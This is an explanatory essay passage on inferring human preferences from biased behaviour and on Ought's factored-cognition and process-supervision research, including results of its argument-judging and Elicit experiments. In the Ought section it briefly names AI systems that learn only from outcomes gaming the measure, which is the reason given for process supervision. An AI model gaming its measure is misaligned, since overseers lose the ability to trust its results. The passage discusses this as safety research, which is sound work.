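| Ignores rewards and outputs her behaviour | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |
| Her real planner, applied to the negative of the rewards | The negative of her real rewards | She wants the opposite of what she seems to want |

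The first three pairs are short because they need little more than a description of her behaviour, which any explanation has to contain in some form. A sensible explanation also has to state how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, provided the programming language is reasonable. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is longer, partly because people differ so much over what counts as rational. The last row doesn't depend on that argument. Its two minus signs cancel, so it predicts the same behaviour as the sensible pair and is almost exactly as simple.

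Softmax choice has the same symmetry. Since α · *U* equals (−α) · (−*U*), the posterior formula assigns the same likelihood to someone who seeks what they like and someone with the opposite preferences who seeks what they dislike. The book's procrastination model excludes the second explanation because its prior contains only positive values of α. The theorem therefore does not invalidate the restaurant inferences, but it shows that they depend on the modeller's choice of planners as much as on the walks, and more walks would not remove that dependence.

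Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices normative assumptions, and point out that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong's post *Three anchorings: number, attitude, and taste* proposes taking the assumptions from the models people have of themselves and each other. The first restaurant experiment gives this some support, since the judges' favourite explanations were also the ones the model's planners allow.

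Other evidence can also narrow the choice of planner. Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate discount rates. *Hyperbolic discounting*, from the ekw-lectures notes, explains that they look for something that affects people's decisions without changing how much they enjoy each period, then compare similar people who expect different futures.

Willingness to commit is also useful evidence. Imagine a perfectly patient woman whose forecasts of how much she will enjoy something get noisier the further ahead she looks. She sensibly shrinks each forecast towards a prior guess of zero. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, and equals the variance of her prior after one minute, she gives a forecast a weight of 1/(1 + delay), with the delay in minutes. This is the hyperbolic curve with *k* = 1, so on average she values the doughnut and the café just as the naive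 discounter does. But she has no reason to take a road that avoids the doughnut shop, because she expects to judge better when she gets there. A detour is therefore evidence that someone foresees temptation rather than that they forecast poorly. It can't rule out the degenerate pairs, which fit any behaviour, but it does distinguish between two plausible planners.

Another possibility is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. It also needs assumptions. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, such work has assumed either that the planner is close to noisily rational or that the system can first learn from examples of planning with known rewards.

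### Assuming the wrong kind of person

An observer can also choose a planner that is plausible but wrong. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) considers people whose choices come from two decision systems. An observer who treats these people as rational can infer the wrong goals and then recommend changes that leave them worse off.

Researchers have continued to model biases that an observer can allow for. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study biases in what people notice during everyday tasks such as driving. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More than Irrational*, recovered a simulated agent's memory limit from fewer than 100 steps of navigation. A simulation has a true answer to check against, which the restaurant experiments lacked, but success in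 a simulation doesn't show that real people forget the way the simulated agent does.

Even if a model assumes the right type of bias, the strength of that bias may not be fixed. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured the same people's discounting repeatedly and found that it varied systematically within individuals. The book's model gives each person a single *k*, so anyone using it would have to attribute such changes to noise or to something else about the person.

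An observer can also misjudge whether the person is trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of a robot that watches someone walk to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person goes where she wants within the rules, and if grass is allowed she is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement. A pedagogic person always walks on the grass if it is allowed, to show that it is. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her use the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/3 if the robot assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is pedagogic. In the second case, the robot is certain of something false if grass is allowed and she was only walking to work.

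The pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching it, reasons one level deeper than the literal robot. Milli and Dragan prove that when the person and the robot share a goal, mistaking a literal person for a teacher is at least as harmful as mistaking a teacher for a literal person. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher has adapted to that robot. Replacing the literal robot with a pedagogic one cannot improve the result with a literal person, because the literal robot is already the best response to her.

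They then tested both robots on data from 60 people who had walked through grids of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. They compared routes from people acting only for themselves with routes from people who knew that a learner would be watching. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people acting for themselves than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though not significantly. Milli and Dragan suspect that this is because people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the pedagogic robot more.

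Estimating how pedagogic each person was did not help. Milli and Dragan found that a model can predict people's actions more accurately and still lead the robot to worse conclusions about what they want. For a method that judges each planner by how well it predicts actions, this is a harder problem than a missing bias.

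## How much of this work carried over to Ought?

By 2017, Stuhlmüller had moved on to a different problem at Ought, a nonprofit he cofounded. He was working on how machine learning could help people think. Open Philanthropy, an early funder, described Ought's goal as research and tools that use machine learning for deliberation. Ought's main project was factored cognition, or solving a hard thinking task by splitting it into small subtasks, each done with little context.

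Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of multiplying 351 by 5019. One person receives the problem and asks two others for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019. They reply with 1,505,700 and 250,950. The first person then asks someone else to add these numbers and the remaining 5019, and passes on the answer, 1,761,669. Everyone has at most 15 minutes, and each helper sees only one question, which they can split further.

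Ought hoped that AI systems would eventually do the small steps, so that people could check both an answer and how the system reached it. It later called this process supervision. In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun gave two main reasons for it. Some tasks, such as long-range forecasting, have no outcome that anyone can check in time, and a system that learns only from measured results may learn to game the measure.

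### Shared people and shared money

Two of the researchers behind the biased-agent models, Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans, worked at Ought. Evans, who led the writing of agentmodels.org, became a research scientist there in 2019 (Evans, 2020, *Curriculum Vitae*). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, also awarded the two of them grants of $227,000 in 2015 for inferring human values and $225,000 in 2018 for factored cognition.

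According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, the 2015 grant paid for the papers on biased agents, the online book and a new project on predicting people's considered judgements from signals that are easier to collect. Ought and the University of Oxford published the results of that project in 2018. The grant's full title was *Inferring Human Values: Learning "Ought", not "Is"*, but Kumar does not connect it with the organisation's name. The match may be a coincidence, because philosophers commonly use "ought" and "is" to contrast what should be with what is.

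On his website, Stuhlmüller says his earlier research on probabilistic programming, reasoning about other minds and decision theory "still informs how I think about building AI that reasons well." In that passage, he doesn't connect nested conditioning with any particular decision at Ought.

In its early writing, Ought credits sources other than the 2014 article. In *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, Stuhlmüller (2017) proposed that software should learn to make small edits to a page of readable notes instead of predicting the next line of a conversation. He based this on his own notes about dialog markets, a scheme for paying people and machines for useful contributions to a conversation. He did not mention probabilistic programming. In the taxonomy, Ought says that most of the ideas come from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. His work on amplification,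 in which people delegate parts of a task to further copies of themselves, is a documented source for the recursion in factored cognition.

### Programs made of questions

Even so, factored cognition closely resembles the earlier programs. In the meeting game, `choose-bar` calls itself until a depth counter reaches zero. In Ought's system, one question leads to others until a budget runs out, and each person decides how much of the budget to give each sub-question. Ought noted that the system was close to Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and could in principle carry out any computation. In 2018, Stuhlmüller gave conditioning as an example.

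Ought also hired people with a background in programming languages. In July 2018, it was looking for engineers with experience in functional programming, and ideally in building interpreters or compilers (Ought, 2018). By December, Derek Elkins had built Affable, which Ought (2018) described as effectively an interpreter for a simple functional language, with people supplying the code as needed. Affable stored what people did and reused it. Elkins tested this on the lambda calculus, a minimal notation that can express any computation. After people worked through two short expressions, Affable could evaluate every later one by itself.

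Two examples were enough because participants could work without seeing all the data. For example, someone who has to find the length of a list might see only a label for it. They ask whether the list is empty and, if it isn't, ask for the length of everything after the first item and add one. Because they never look at the contents, the same steps work for any list.

Affable and Stuhlmüller and Goodman's dynamic programming algorithm both reuse answers, but the algorithm was designed for queries that an ordinary table of stored results can't handle. Affable's store was much closer to such a table, which programmers had used for decades, so this similarity is weak evidence of influence.

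Another similarity is the use of a program's trace, the record of each step in a run. In 2011, Stuhlmüller, David Wingate and Goodman labelled each random choice in a program by its place in the trace, so that a sampling algorithm could change one choice and keep track of the others. At Ought, the trace was for people looking for mistakes. Ought's taxonomy proposed a command that would let a participant examine the whole tree of questions, for instance to see how the budget had been used.

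In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Ought researchers Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues described another group's "language model cascades" as probabilistic programs that combine language models with random variables, but they did not describe their own language-model programs that way.

### From preferences to considered judgements

The biggest difference is that Ought's programs, unlike Sally's observer, don't condition on anyone's behaviour. In factored cognition, one person asks another a question and uses the answer. The program doesn't compare that answer with an observed action or infer what the other person wants, so it needs no normalising constant or theory of mind. Ought explicitly treats the human worker as a black box.

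The aim changed as well. Models of biased agents try to infer what people want from choices that may be mistaken. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) started from a similar concern in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. A student may like a video lecture after 30 seconds but rate it badly after checking its facts, and a recommender that learns from clicks will miss this. They proposed predicting what the student would say after more thought, rather than modelling the student's bias. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects this to factored cognition by explaining that Ought wanted fast systems that could predict the answers of slower, more careful processes.

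The study used two tasks. In one, people estimated whether a statement such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" was true, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged claims by US politicians and could search the web. Each person gave a probability after a few seconds and could revise it twice. For the last revision, they had up to three more minutes on the estimation task and six on the political one. The researchers collected more than 25,000 judgements from over 800 people and tested whether algorithms could predict the final answers.

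On the estimation task, always predicting 50 per cent gave a mean squared error of 0.138. The best method reduced this to 0.098, but it only pooled everyone's answers to the same question and ignored the question's content and who was answering. Even after the researchers removed 97 per cent of the final judgements from the training data, its error rose only to 0.114. This is less encouraging because people's fast and slow answers were often similar.

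Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset had serious limitations and was unlikely to be good for testing algorithms. Fast and slow answers were similar, and the team could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally accurate, which would leave little for an algorithm to learn about individuals. The dataset also had too few questions for an algorithm to learn from their wording. Two team members tried to predict the slow answers by hand and did about as well as simple models. In its review of the project, Ought wrote that Stuhlmüller had spent about 400 hours on it and that the scientific gain was small for the work involved.

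### Judging one step of an argument

Ought ran its first group experiments on factored cognition in late 2018. Groups of seven to ten people worked together online, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few in their one-hour sessions. Ought treated these sessions as practice in running experiments and drew no firm conclusion about whether factored cognition works.

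For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) gave people a narrower task. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert built an argument for the claim from quotes in the review and sometimes intermediate claims. A second expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

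The analysis covered 2,722 judgements on arguments for 49 claims, 24 of them true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought had to decide how to combine their estimates and how high the result had to be for a step to pass. For each type of argument, it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of accepted claims true:

| What the argument contained | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
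|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, intermediate claims and quotes | 91% | 42% | 69% |

With the longest arguments, the procedure accepted only one false claim, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. The result also depended on very cautious settings, which took almost the lowest estimate for each step and required it to be above 23 per cent. With a less extreme way of combining estimates and a cutoff of 50 per cent, accuracy fell from 69 per cent to 59, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51. Because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, the 69 per cent is probably too high. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle.

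Some errors came from a lack of context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. The full review made clear that they were older, but no short quote from it did.

Judges also overlooked missing evidence, and nested conditioning explains why this is a mistake. An expert who wants to support a claim will normally choose the best quotes available, so weak quotes suggest that the review has no better ones. The learner in the dice example reasons the same way after noticing that the teacher did not show red. Ought proposed giving judges better instructions and having the second expert write rebuttals in their own words, but it did not propose modeling how the first expert chose the quotes.

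### Language models take over the steps

By 2023, Ought was using language models for the subtasks. Reppert and colleagues describe a developer who splits a task into a few steps, runs the program on examples with known answers, and finds the step that caused each error. The developer then improves that step, often by splitting it further, and runs the program again. To make errors easier to find, Ought built ICE, a tool that displays the inputs and outputs of every step in a run.

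One program had to describe the placebo in a clinical trial. At first it ranked the paragraphs of the trial's paper and gave the top one to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model. This often failed because the chosen paragraph didn't contain the answer. The revised program checked every paragraph for signs of a placebo and used the most relevant ones to write the description. In a test on only 20 new papers, the number of correct answers rose from 5 to 13, or from 25 to 65 per cent.

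The same program's accuracy at deciding whether a trial used a placebo at all rose from 71 to 98 per cent on 48 trials. Part of the revision imitated how a researcher reads a trial, by listing the groups of participants and looking for one that received a placebo. The traces in ICE showed that nearly all the improvement came instead from checking each paragraph. A simple keyword search reached 94 per cent, although it described only 10 per cent of the placebos correctly.

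A second task was to report how well participants had kept to their treatment. Accuracy rose from 53 to 70 per cent on 135 groups. The papers didn't give this information for 79 of those groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59 per cent, more than the original program. A third task was to answer questions about research papers on language processing, and accuracy rose from 38 to 69 per cent.

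These gains show that inspecting and revising individual steps can improve a program. They are weaker evidence for process supervision as a safety method, because the developers always had the correct answers, and the method matters most when nobody has them. Reppert and colleagues also found that splitting the tasks helped mainly because it let the model make better use of long papers. Current models can handle much longer texts, so they may gain less from splitting.

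All three tasks came out of work on Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant. In April 2022, *Ought's theory of change* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) already described Ought as an applied machine learning lab and explained its work mainly through Elicit. The following year, Charlie George and Stuhlmüller introduced Factored Verification, an automated check for false statements in summaries of academic papers. They estimated that GPT-4 made 0.84 such errors per summary, and 0.46 after correcting itself using the method's criticisms.

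Stuhlmüller now refers to Ought in the past tense and is chief executive of Elicit. The company focuses on the life sciences, where it helps researchers and analysts bring together evidence for high-stakes decisions.
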